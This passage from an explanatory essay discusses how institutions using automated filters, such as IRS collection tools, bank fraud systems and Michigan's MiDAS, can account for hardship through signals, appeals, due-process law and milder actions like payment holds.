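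According to Tax Notes, this cut-off exempts 85% of the people whom the algorithm finds unable to pay, with an error of only 3% in the other direction. Unlike the 82% above, the 85% is informative about misses, since it implies that the filter fails to protect 15% of the people the algorithm would flag. But it compares one estimate of hardship with another, so it can't reveal people whom both miss, such as a pensioner with a comfortable income and ruinous medical bills.

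The filter suits automatic decisions because it protects people without anyone having to call them. The former Advocate proposes the same approach for tax refunds that the IRS keeps to cover old debts. The agency can release a levy or change an instalment agreement, but it can't reverse the seizure of a refund, so there is no time for an interview. If the signal suggests hardship, the IRS should pay the refund.

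### Why the IRS refused

The IRS rejected the algorithm when the Advocate's office recommended it in 2018. It replied, in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #15*, that the living-expense allowances are averages. A taxpayer may spend more or less, or may not have the expense at all, so only examining their circumstances can show whether they can pay.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service accepts this as a reason not to let the algorithm decide, but says the flag is only a starting point for that examination. This is a good answer, and the objection applies to the IRS's own practice at least as much as to the algorithm, because the IRS doesn't look at individual circumstances at all under a streamlined agreement. The IRS also relies on the same allowances to work out what a person can pay under other kinds of agreement, though in those cases it has the person's actual expenses too.

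The IRS changed its argument after the 2020 study. In its second reply, recorded in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Can Systemically Identify Taxpayers at Risk of Economic Hardship*, the agency called the idea "an interesting one" but declined the recommendation. It said that income and presumed expenses can't show conclusively that a person is unable to pay. Its main worry, however, was that the flag would send more people into lengthy interviews about their finances, so the IRS could serve fewer taxpayers overall. It also asked for further research, including a comparison with cases in which it had found people unable to pay, which is the test that could reveal whom the flag misses.

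The interviews could be a serious burden. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *TAS Act Would Require the IRS to Proactively Notify Taxpayers at Risk* (2025) estimates that 36% of people who made streamlined agreements through the IRS's automated collection system in fiscal year 2024 were potentially at risk of hardship. If the same share applied to all of the more than 3.3 million streamlined agreements made that year, the flag would require about 1.2 million extra interviews.

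Whether the interviews are worthwhile depends on the same trade-off as in the payment example. If an interview costs $50 in staff time and inconvenience, and keeping someone out of an agreement they can't afford is worth $500, the IRS should ask whenever the chance of hardship is above 10%. The interviews could be worthwhile even if most of the flags were wrong. These figures are again illustrative, and the IRS would need real ones. Interviews would also save the IRS some of the work of dealing with defaults. In fiscal year 2019, nearly 15% of all instalment agreements defaulted within 12 months.

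Congress may require a simpler version of the flag. The Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act (TAS Act) would give the IRS 12 months to set up a programme that identifies people with tax debts who are "reasonably likely" to be in economic hardship, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of the Chairman's Mark of the "Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act"* (2026). When one of them asked for an instalment agreement, the IRS would have to tell them about alternatives, including paying only part of the debt, settling it for less, or having the agency suspend collection. The proposal doesn't require an interview, so a wrong flag would result in little more than an unnecessary message, but people in hardship would still have to act on the information themselves.

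Within two years of enactment, the IRS would have to report to Congress on the programme's accuracy and whether it could serve other purposes. That report would be of limited use if it only repeated the agreement rate.

The Senate passed the bill without objection on 30 September 2026 by replacing the text of H.R. 5349, a narrower bill that the House of Representatives had already passed (Erb, 2026, *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*). The House therefore still has to agree to the new text, and the bill dies if Congress doesn't pass the new text before its term ends. On 10 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced that it and other business groups were urging the House to pass the bill quickly (*Coalition in Support of the TAS Act*, 2026).

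### Accepting false alarms in trauma care

In emergency medicine, a whole service takes into account that some errors do more harm than others. Ambulance crews must decide within minutes whether to take an injured person to a trauma centre, a hospital with surgeons and equipment ready for life-threatening injuries. Taking a seriously injured patient elsewhere, called undertriage, can be fatal, whereas taking someone with minor injuries to a trauma centre, called overtriage, mostly wastes money and staff time.

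The American College of Surgeons accepts much more overtriage than undertriage. In the 2014 edition of its standards, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient*, it aims to keep undertriage below 5% but accepts overtriage of about 25% to 35%. Definitions of overtriage vary, but researchers who test the triage rules for ambulance crews often express the targets as identifying at least 95% of seriously injured patients and correctly ruling out at least 65% of the others.

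Suppose crews attend 1,000 injured people, 50 of whom have serious injuries. A service that just met these targets would take 47 or 48 of the 50 to a trauma centre and miss two or three. It would also take about 332 people who didn't need to go, so only one in eight of the patients it took there would be seriously injured. That precision would be terrible for a fraud filter, but the service accepts it because a needless trip does much less harm than a missed injury.

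Trauma services don't estimate how much each patient has to lose. Undertriage is dangerous for anyone with serious injuries, so one lenient threshold can serve everybody. A bank would find this much harder to copy, because a wrongful block would only annoy most of its customers. If it approved every payment with up to an 87% probability of fraud to protect the few who would lose $500, it would let through a great deal of theft. It needs a hardship signal to identify the customers who warrant that leniency.

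Even in trauma care, the threshold can be too lenient. Each patient who doesn't need that care takes up a bed and a team, and if too many arrive at once, the next seriously injured person has to wait.

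## The case for deciding first and correcting on appeal

A hardship signal only works for circumstances that someone anticipated. The tax algorithm allows for rent and food because its designers knew people need them. It can't allow for a tenant whose landlord will change the locks on Friday, or a parent who needs a plane ticket tonight because a child is in hospital abroad. No list of fields will cover every such case, but the affected person knows what the decision will do to them. On this view, the system should apply one threshold to everybody and let people who would suffer badly from the result appeal.

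Waiting for appeals also saves effort and protects privacy, because reviewers examine only contested cases and only the people who object have to reveal anything about their health or savings.

The payment example from the previous section, in which 5% of customers would lose $500 from a wrongful block, gives an idea of what appeals could achieve. At a 40% probability of fraud, blocking everyone costs $21.85 per payment. Of this, $15 is harm to honest customers with high stakes, who make just three in every hundred of the blocked payments. Suppose that all of these customers appeal, that nobody else does, and that a reviewer who costs $10 per case always gets the answer right. The average cost then depends on when the reviewer lifts the block:

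| When the reviewer lifts the block | Average cost per payment |
|---|---|
| Before any harm | $7.15 |
| After half of the harm | $14.65 |
| After all of the harm | $22.15 |

An immediate review does better than even deciding with perfect knowledge of everyone's stakes, which cost $8.25, because the reviewer also finds out which payments are honest. But if more than about 41% of the harm happens before the correction, using the imperfect hardship signal, which cost $13.35, does better than review. A review that comes too late to prevent any harm only adds the cost of the review.

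The case for appeals therefore depends heavily on interim harm, which was the main issue in two US Supreme Court cases of the 1970s.

### Goldberg and Mathews

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court examined how New York City stopped people's welfare payments. The city sent recipients a letter giving its reasons, and they had seven days to ask a higher official for a review. They could send a written statement but couldn't appear in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. Recipients could then ask for a full hearing and, if they won, receive everything the city had wrongly withheld.

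The Court ruled that the constitutional right to due process required a hearing before the payments stopped, because a wrongly cut-off recipient might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that people who must spend their days finding food and shelter are less able to fight a bureaucracy. The city had argued that holding hearings only afterwards saves money, since most people accept a termination without challenge. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but it considered the harm to eligible people more important.

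George Eldridge relied on this ruling two years later. He had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and a back condition. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability appeared to have ended. He replied that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. It stopped his benefits anyway. He sued for a hearing before any cut-off, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

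The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), an official reprint of the majority opinion, gives the three factors that a court should consider:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much an additional safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

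These factors work much like the threshold rule for fraud. Suppose a wrongful termination does $4,000 of harm, and a hearing beforehand would reduce the chance of one by five percentage points. The hearing is then worth holding if it costs less than $200. The Court said due process involves more than weighing costs this way, but much of its reasoning follows this pattern.

On the first factor, the Court reasoned that a recipient who eventually won would receive full back payment, so only an uninterrupted income was at stake. Disability benefits also don't depend on financial need, so a recipient might have savings or a working spouse, and could apply for welfare if not. On the second, the Court thought officials could judge medical reports on paper more reliably than they could judge a welfare recipient's honesty. On the third, it worried that almost everyone would ask for a hearing if benefits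 continued until it took place, and that paying for this might leave less money for other people who deserved help.

The Court admitted that the first part of this argument had weaknesses. A final decision came more than a year after benefits were cut off, and someone too disabled to work could hardly take a temporary job in the meantime. The Court said the hardship "may be significant". According to a footnote, disabled workers' families had average savings and other liquid assets of $4,862 in 1965, but the median was $940, so the typical family had much less to fall back on than the average figure.

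The Court explained that procedural rules are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". It was discussing how often a disability case depends on someone's honesty, but it treated hardship the same way. It considered how much disability recipients generally need the money, rather than how much Eldridge needed it.

Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented. He called it speculative to assume that disability recipients would suffer only a limited loss. He wrote that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on the family's home, creditors repossessed their furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

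Brennan took this account from the oral argument, where it was less clear. According to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, Eldridge's lawyer first agreed that the family would have lost the house in any event, then said he had misunderstood the question and that the benefits would have paid the mortgage. When a justice asked whether the lower court had made any finding on this, the lawyer replied that the case there had only been about the agency's procedures. The foreclosure is therefore a plausible but unproven example of interim harm. The lawyer also said that the agency had stopped Eldridge's benefits twice before and that he had won them back at a hearing both times, but winning them back again would not have recovered a foreclosed house.

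Eldridge had gone to court without completing the agency's own appeals, which would normally have ended his case. Earlier in the same opinion, the Court agreed to hear it anyway because he had an arguable claim that back payments couldn't make up for a wrongful cut-off. An arguable claim can still fail, so hearing the case doesn't contradict the final ruling, but it makes the Court's reliance on back payment harder to accept.

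### Stakes by type of benefit

Under the two cases, courts judge the stakes by type of benefit rather than by person. A welfare recipient gets a hearing before benefits stop even if a relative would support them for a year, while a disability recipient doesn't, even if they are about to lose their home. Elkan's card matrix similarly assigns a fixed $20 to every wrongful block, but it uses a single average where the cases use one for each type of benefit.

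Basing the right to a hearing before payments stop on the type of benefit is practical, because if it depended on each person's hardship, the agency might need a hearing to decide who gets one. The type of benefit is also a rough indicator of hardship. In 1974 about a quarter of disabled workers on Social Security also received a separate benefit for people in financial need, and they could have a hearing before that benefit stopped. But this indicator misses anyone whose savings have run out and who hasn't applied for the second benefit.

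### What the law requires in December 2026

The US guarantee of due process binds the government, so the insulin buyer can't use it against a bank. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers companies too. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal effects on someone or "similarly significantly" affect them. An organisation can still make such decisions in some situations, such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract requires it. It must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

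This test is about the effect on the individual, so a court could in principle find that refusing an $80 payment significantly affects the insulin buyer but not the headphones buyer. However, an organisation has to set up its review process before it hears from either buyer, so it is likely to consider whether such refusals are usually significant. The test only decides who gets these rights, so someone who stands to lose a home has the same rights as someone who narrowly passes. Article 22 doesn't suspend the decision during the review or require the reviewer to consider hardship.

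The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* dates the change to 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the old law generally prohibited significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, whereas the new law generally permits them with safeguards. The new law keeps the "similarly significant" test. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People depend more on these rights of appeal now that the general prohibition is gone.

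The looser rules don't apply to decisions that involve special category data, such as health information, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026). A bank whose software considered a customer's diabetes could therefore face tighter limits on automation than one whose software ignored it.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which could help someone prepare an appeal. Under Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, an organisation must explain what role the AI played in a decision and the decision's main elements. This applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

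Article 86 gives some weight to the person's own view of the harm, but the Act first sorts AI systems by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding eligibility for public benefits and scoring people's creditworthiness, but excludes detecting financial fraud. Article 86 can therefore cover a decision to stop someone's benefits, but not a fraud filter's decision to block a payment, even if the payment was for insulin.

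It is also doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The right appears to have been in force since 2 August 2026, the starting date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable that day. The amendments that the European Union published in July 2026 don't postpone Article 86, but they postpone the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and the right depends on that classification.

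Even after the classification takes effect, the amended Act will mostly exempt systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

### What an appeal needs to reveal the stake

A right to review won't reveal how much is at stake unless people know about the decision. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes parents whom automated systems wrongly listed as owing child support. Some never received notice, so courts ruled against them by default. A useful notice also gives reasons. Idaho's formula for setting care budgets cut funding for thousands of people with developmental disabilities. A lawyer quoted in *States' Automated Systems Are Trapping Citizens in Bureaucratic Nightmares* (de la Garza, 2020) said the state refused to tell people how it had calculated their budgets.

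The notice should also make clear that hardship matters. A buyer who sees only the word "declined" has no reason to think that mentioning insulin would help, and may spend the whole call proving their identity.

People need enough time to object, but they also need an answer before the harm happens. Eldridge had a generous six months to request a first review, but the whole process took over a year. The first review, which officials did on paper, had a median wait of two months and produced about three quarters of all reversals. A quick first check can therefore correct many errors without a full hearing. But two months is far too long for someone who has to pay rent, and a person without insulin needs an answer the same day.

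The format of a review affects what people can tell the reviewer. In *Goldberg*, the Court rejected written statements as the only option because many recipients couldn't write effectively or afford help. It also noted that people who speak to the decision maker can adapt their argument to what that person seems to consider important. In *Mathews*, the Court accepted a detailed questionnaire because it identified the relevant information precisely. But the questionnaire covered medical treatment and work, so Eldridge could have answered every question fully without mentioning his mortgage.

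Finally, the reviewer needs permission to act on what they learn. In the payment example, a filter based on average harm has a threshold of about 31%, so it blocks a payment with a 40% chance of being fraudulent. Suppose the buyer appeals and would lose $500, but can't immediately prove that the payment is honest. A reviewer who may only check accuracy will find that the estimate is sound and the filter applied the threshold correctly, and uphold the block. A reviewer who may consider hardship can use that customer's threshold of about 87% and let the payment through.

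Hardship can't change whether someone is eligible for benefits, since losing a house, for example, doesn't make a person disabled. But hardship can be a reason to review the case sooner, or to wait for the result before stopping payments.

Under US law, hardship can count when the Social Security Administration recovers overpayments. The agency may have to waive the debt if the person was not at fault and recovery would defeat the purpose of the law or be "against equity and good conscience". In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people who request this waiver in writing can have an oral hearing before the agency starts taking the money back. The reviewer can then consider the person's circumstances and conduct before the recovery does any harm. By contrast, someone in Eldridge's position had a hearing only after the cut-off, and it was about his medical condition.

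### Whether reviewers correct the computer

An appeal to a human achieves little if the human accepts the computer's decision without checking it. Citron argues that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer's decision is right, which makes them more likely to confirm its errors. Some systems also make their decisions hard to check. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas, for example, kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so a reviewer could not reconstruct how the result was reached.

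An expert could examine the software, but Citron expects the *Mathews* test to rule this out as too expensive in an individual case. Suppose an expert charges $30,000 to find a fault that cost one claimant $3,000. The fee is more than that case is worth, but if the same fault cost a thousand people $3,000 each, finding it is worth up to $3 million. Citron therefore wants agencies to supplement hearings with their own quality control of the whole system. This would find software errors more efficiently, although it wouldn't show which of those thousand people was about to lose a home.

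There is also evidence that reviewers overturn wrong decisions. Eldridge had earlier won twice at hearings he attended in person, at least once after an official had upheld the decision on paper. In Idaho, advocates told de la Garza that human reviewers often found the formula's budgets too low. These examples come from people who were challenging the decisions, so they can't show how often reviewers catch errors in general.

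Reversal rates don't reliably measure how often first decisions are wrong. In *Mathews*, the parties' figures ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted. The Court also noted that recipients could submit new evidence at any stage, and that 30% to 40% of appeals led to a fresh medical examination, so a reversal didn't always mean that the first official had misjudged the file. This favours appeals, since their main purpose is to bring in information that the first decision lacked.

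### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's experience is a warning about relying on later correction. By late 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. In 2011, Michigan's auditor general found that the agency might have failed to recover hundreds of millions of dollars in fraud penalties. The state hired private companies to build and run the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which determined whether people were eligible for unemployment benefits, tracked their cases and could intercept their tax refunds.

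In 2014, the agency used MiDAS to open 26,882 fraud cases, more than five times the usual number. De la Garza reports that the system wrongly accused around 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The agency had recently faced criticism for missing fraud, so it had a strong incentive to look for more, while the accused bore most of the harm from false accusations.

One of them was Justin Perry, a chef who had lost his job. The state fined him $10,000 while his wife, Lindsay, was 30 weeks pregnant and on bed rest. It seized the couple's tax refunds three years in a row. A lender repossessed their van, and in 2017 they filed for bankruptcy.

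That year Michigan reversed the charges and paid them back $6,000, which went to their bankruptcy lawyers. Three years later, Lindsay Perry said that because of the bankruptcy they still couldn't get a mortgage, lease a car or rent an apartment on their own. A record of the error in dollars would include the cancelled fine and the returned money, but not the damage to the family's credit.

Many of the accused appealed, and the agency repeatedly turned some of them down. Lawyers who took these cases found that the state often had no evidence for the accusations. The Sugar Law Center, a non-profit in Detroit, fought about 500 cases and won nine in ten, though its lawyers may have picked strong ones. This success rate suggests that reviewers could recognise the errors when someone insisted on seeing the evidence, but most people who have just lost their job don't have a lawyer to do this.

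The broader correction was slow too. The state kept using the system through 2015. A 2017 law required staff to make fraud determinations manually, and a court settlement that year required the agency to review the system's findings from October 2013 to August 2015. By May 2020 Michigan had refunded more than $20 million, about $500 for each person wrongly accused, and some advocates said it owed far more. A lawsuit that began in 2015 was still in the state courts.

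Suing for compensation can also fail entirely. In 1988, the US Supreme Court held that people who had wrongly lost federal disability benefits couldn't sue the responsible officials for damages, even if the officials had violated due process.

Supporters of appeals can reasonably reply that Michigan barely had a working appeal process, so its failure is weak evidence against a good one. A prompt hearing at which the agency had to produce its evidence might have cleared Justin Perry before the first tax refund was due. A case in Idaho offers some support for this. The state's formula would have nearly halved the care budget of Christie Mathwig, who has muscular dystrophy and needs help even to roll over in bed, but a statewide court order reversed the decision before the cut took effect. Mathwig believes the cut would have killed her.

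But an institution can't improve its appeals process until it notices that the process is failing. Fast Enterprises, one of the companies behind MiDAS, said its software had worked as the state intended. One of its partners argued that the state would have fixed the system right away if it had been wrong, so its continued use was good evidence that it was never wrong. That inference would be fair if complaints had reached someone willing to act on them. The Perrys had called the agency, sent it messages online and repeatedly gone there in person.

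## The case for making every error less harmful

Hardship signals and appeals both depend on someone finding out what an error would do to the affected person. The fourth option works without that knowledge. If a system can't identify whose payment matters most, the institution can design it to choose actions that do little damage to anyone if they are wrong and that staff can quickly undo.

The philosopher Frank Jackson described a choice with this structure in 1991, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him. Jill cannot tell which is which, so she should prescribe drug A.

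Drug A seems the obvious choice, but choosing it contradicts the natural idea that people should do whatever is most likely to be best. Drug A has no chance of being best, because one of the other two drugs, B or C, is certain to do better. The encyclopedia gives death a value of −100, a partial cure +90 and a complete cure +100. Drug A then has an expected value of 90, while B and C have 0 each. On these numbers, Jill should choose drug B only if she is more than 95% sure that it is the complete cure.

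Jackson argued that a guide to action must in some sense "be present to the agent's mind" (quoted in Heydari Fard, 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*). If drug B is the cure, that fact can't guide Jill, because she doesn't know it. The encyclopedia adds that Jill would deserve blame for prescribing B even if John recovered. By the same reasoning, a bank that blocks an insulin purchase without knowing what is at stake takes a serious risk, even if the buyer turns out to have a second card.

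### Holding a payment for confirmation

The earlier example involved an $80 payment with a 40% chance of being fraudulent. A wrongful block would cost 5% of customers $500 each and the rest $5 each, and the filter could only block or approve. Suppose it can also hold the payment for a few minutes while the customer confirms it with one tap on their phone. The hold costs the bank $4, the same as a block. It stops 90% of fraud and does 2% of the harm of a block. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

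| Action | Cost if fraudulent | Cost if honest, low stakes | Cost if honest, high stakes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | $80 | $0 | $0 | $32.00 |
| Hold | $12 | $4.10 | $14 | $7.56 |
| Block | $4 | $9 | $504 | $21.85 |

The hold resembles drug A. Another action would have been cheaper whatever the truth about the payment, but the hold has the lowest average cost because it avoids both the $80 theft and the $504 block. It costs slightly less than the $8.25 for choosing perfectly between blocking and approving with full knowledge of everyone's stakes.

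If the bank could hold payments and also knew each customer's stakes, it would block payments from low-stakes customers and hold the rest, at an average cost of $7.31 per payment. Knowing the stakes would then save only about 25 cents per payment, compared with $13.60 when the bank could only block or approve. A good hold therefore removes most of the reason to ask customers about their health or savings.

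The hold is much less attractive if it stops less fraud. If it stops only 70%, the average cost rises to $13.96, slightly more than the $13.35 for the imperfect hardship signal. If it stops less than about 45%, the bank would do better to block everyone.

The message about the hold must also reach the customers with the most to lose. A customer down to the last doses of insulin may have a flat phone battery, for example. If one in ten of the high-stakes customers misses the message and suffers the full harm of a block, the average cost rises to $9.03. The bank also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. Refusing the payment turns the hold into a block, while releasing it lets a thief succeed by using the card when the cardholder is asleep.

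Adding a hold also changes who gets stopped. A filter that used the average harm and could only approve or block would block payments with a fraud probability above about 31%. With a hold, the least harmful policy is to approve payments below about 6%, hold those between 6% and 78%, and block the rest. Many honest customers whose payments used to go straight through would now have to confirm them.

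Each interruption is trivial, but the same people could face one at every checkout if the model keeps rating them as suspicious. Heydari Fard criticises Jackson's theory using the case of someone who suspects the only African American in a room of theft because of crime statistics. She argues that this conclusion can be rational under the theory and still deserve moral blame. A bank that used similar statistics to choose whom to interrupt would face the same objection, even if the hold were short.

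The hold costs the bank $7.20, compared with $4 for a block, because it lets some fraud through. As with the hardship signal, the bank has no financial reason to accept the extra cost unless customers leave or a regulator intervenes.

### Wells Fargo's account freezes

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces US consumer finance law, penalised two large banks for how they froze customers' accounts, among other violations. Neither bank admitted or denied the findings.

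From at least 2011 until October 2016, an automated system at Wells Fargo flagged accounts with suspect deposits for employees to review, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank. When Wells Fargo believed, largely because of this system, that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the entire account and the customer's other accounts. More than a million customers lost access to all their money, for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it.

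When the CFPB announced the order, it blamed a "faulty automated filter" and said the bank could have taken other actions that would not have harmed customers. The system flagged accounts for employees to review rather than acting alone. A better filter would have solved only part of the problem, because the freeze covered much more than was under suspicion.

Suppose a customer has $900 of wages in an account and deposits a $300 cheque that the bank's filter flags as suspicious. With an item-level hold, the customer has to wait for the $300 but can still use the wages to pay rent. The hold protects the bank against a bad cheque just as well as freezing the whole account would. It also protects a customer who accepted a forged cheque in good faith, whom a freeze would hurt even though the filter was right about the deposit.

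Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Whether a bank has a milder option affects how much benefit it can claim for a freeze. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the bank can count all the fraud that the freeze prevents. If it could have held the deposit instead, it can count only the fraud that a hold would not have prevented.

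The order required Wells Fargo to use an item-level hold, or another restraint short of a full freeze, whenever this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still block all transactions when it needed to, for instance if a criminal controlled the whole account. By the time of the order, Wells Fargo had begun using lesser restraints.

The bank also had to pay at least $150 to each affected customer or group of joint account holders, and it paid over $160 million in total for the freezes. The minimum was the same for someone who lived on a credit card for two weeks and someone who missed the rent. A $1.7 billion penalty covered all the violations in the order, most of which concerned car loans, mortgages and fees. Wells Fargo (2025) announced on 28 January that the order had ended.

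### Bank of America's unemployment cards

Bank of America froze the accounts of people who had asked it for help. During the pandemic, it paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards for 12 states, including California. When a cardholder reported a transfer they hadn't authorised, the bank had to investigate. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America, until late September 2020 staff could compare the location of the transaction with the cardholder's home and habits, look at footage from cash machines, and contact the cardholder.

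Reports surged that summer. On 28 September the bank replaced these investigations with a filter. If a report met any one of three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and froze the cardholder's account. The cardholder then couldn't withdraw benefits or receive new ones in the account. In an internal presentation that month, the bank had acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume.

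Between then and June 2021, the bank relied on the filter alone to reject about 188,000 reports from customers. People whose accounts it froze went without benefits for weeks or months. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. In California, the bank also used the filter to reverse more than 11,000 refunds that it had already investigated and paid.

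The freeze was particularly hard to undo in California. Until March 2021, the letters rejecting people's reports didn't mention that the bank had frozen their accounts. From December, the bank sent a separate letter several days after the freeze, but some people never received one. To regain access, cardholders generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment agency, which the bank had not told about the filter. In July 2020, the agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August, it answered and resolved only 1% of calls.

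The bank made an exception for hardship only when a person's complaint reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

On 18 March 2021 the bank kept the same filter but began blocking the card instead of freezing the account. The cardholder still couldn't make any transactions, but they could now prove their identity directly to the bank, which would then lift the block. This gave people a much easier way back to their benefits. The milder action didn't help them recover the money they had reported stolen, because the bank went on rejecting those reports without an investigation until 8 June.

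The order barred the bank from rejecting reports or freezing these accounts solely because of a filter's result. The bank also had to consider all relevant information and let Californians verify their identity with it directly, including at its branches, except in certain cases such as a state request for a freeze.

As compensation, affected customers would receive the value of the transfers the bank had wrongly refused to refund, plus a lump sum for the financial harm they suffered while they had no access to their accounts. Anyone who could document a larger financial loss could ask an independent administrator for more. This came much closer to compensating people for what was at stake for them than Wells Fargo's $150 minimum did, though people had to supply the evidence themselves.

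The CFPB expected this compensation to total hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Reuters' *Bank of America Fined $225 Million for 'Botched' Disbursement of Jobless Benefits*. The CFPB also fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million and also ordered it to compensate customers (OCC, 2022). The OCC has since ended its order (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*).

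### Paying people during a review

Some rules make errors less harmful by giving people money while an institution checks their case. US banks normally have ten business days to investigate a report of an unauthorised transfer. They can take up to 45 calendar days if they provisionally credit the customer with the disputed amount within those ten days. For foreign transfers, debit card purchases and new accounts, the limit can be 90 days. The credit means that the bank, rather than the customer, is without the money during a long investigation.

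The rule still allows a bank to leave someone without the money for about two weeks. It covers only money that has already left an account, so it wouldn't help someone whose bank refused a payment for insulin. It also depends on banks following it, and the CFPB found that Bank of America sometimes failed to pay the credit by the ten-day deadline.

Public agencies can similarly keep paying benefits until they finish a review. *Goldberg* required this for welfare recipients. Eldridge lost his case, but Congress later let people like him, whose disability benefits were stopped on medical grounds, choose to keep receiving them during an appeal. They may have to repay the money if they lose.

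Suppose a review takes a month, the benefit is $600, and 30% of the people who ask for a review turn out to be ineligible. If the agency never recovers what it pays them, continuing payments during the review costs an average of $180 per case. This is worthwhile if a month without benefits would do each eligible person more than about $257 of harm. The harm could easily exceed that for someone who would miss the rent. If the agency can recover half of the money, the threshold falls to about $129.

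But recovery creates its own problem. If an appeal takes a year, someone who loses it could owe $7,200, which they have probably already spent on food and rent. People who fear this debt may turn down payments they are entitled to. If the agency writes off the debt, ineligible people have more reason to appeal just to keep the money coming, which was one of the Supreme Court's worries in *Mathews*.

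### Limits on delays and cut-offs

Other rules limit how suddenly an institution can act, or how long it can make people wait. Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay some outgoing payments for up to four business days, according to guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator. To delay a payment, a bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The aim is to stop scams in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money.

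According to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, a bank may delay a payment only for as long as it needs to contact the payer or others, such as the police. The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything they need to do.

A bank may be able to hold a payment for up to four business days, so one ordered on a Thursday could be delayed until the following Wednesday. For a person who needs medicine that weekend, this does as much damage as a refusal. TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation* notes that the bank must cover interest and charges caused by the delay, including another company's late-payment fee, but not wider losses. Its example is a missed investment opportunity, but the same limit would seem to exclude a night in hospital. The FCA expects that banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach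 in real time, which could help someone explain why a payment can't wait.

Closing an account can be more disruptive than delaying one payment, because the customer may need to move their wages, rent and bills to another account. Since 28 April 2026, UK banks and other payment providers have had to give at least 90 days' notice before they end an open-ended contract, up from two months. They must explain why in enough detail for the customer to understand, and say how to complain. The new rule covers only contracts that began on or after that date, so most existing customers still have the old protection.

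HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) estimates that the rule will cost providers £76.1 million over ten years. It puts no monetary value on the benefits to customers, which it describes as a better experience during the notice period and a "minor to negligible" boost to economic confidence. Having time to move rent payments before an account closes is a real benefit to a family, but it is much harder to price than a bank's software update.

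A rule can also ban the harshest action. Many US states limit when utilities can cut off power to a home where someone is seriously ill or depends on electrical medical equipment, usually once a doctor has certified the need. The company can still pursue the debt, but a billing error won't shut off a ventilator. Because this protection usually depends on a doctor's certificate, it can miss a household that hasn't arranged one. Some states also ban disconnections during extreme weather, which protects people without requiring them to prove hardship.

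### Who can exploit a milder response

Fraudsters benefit from mild treatment too. A person who falsely reports a theft can spend the provisional credit and disappear, and a money launderer with 90 days' notice can empty the account. The UK rule therefore has exceptions. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a provider doesn't have to give any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use its service in connection with a serious crime.

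The government originally proposed a stricter test, requiring the provider to have a reasonable belief. It relaxed the test after firms objected that it would be too hard to meet. The change makes it easier to stop criminals, but an honest customer can lose the 90 days because of a mistaken suspicion of fraud, which is the kind of error an automated filter makes.

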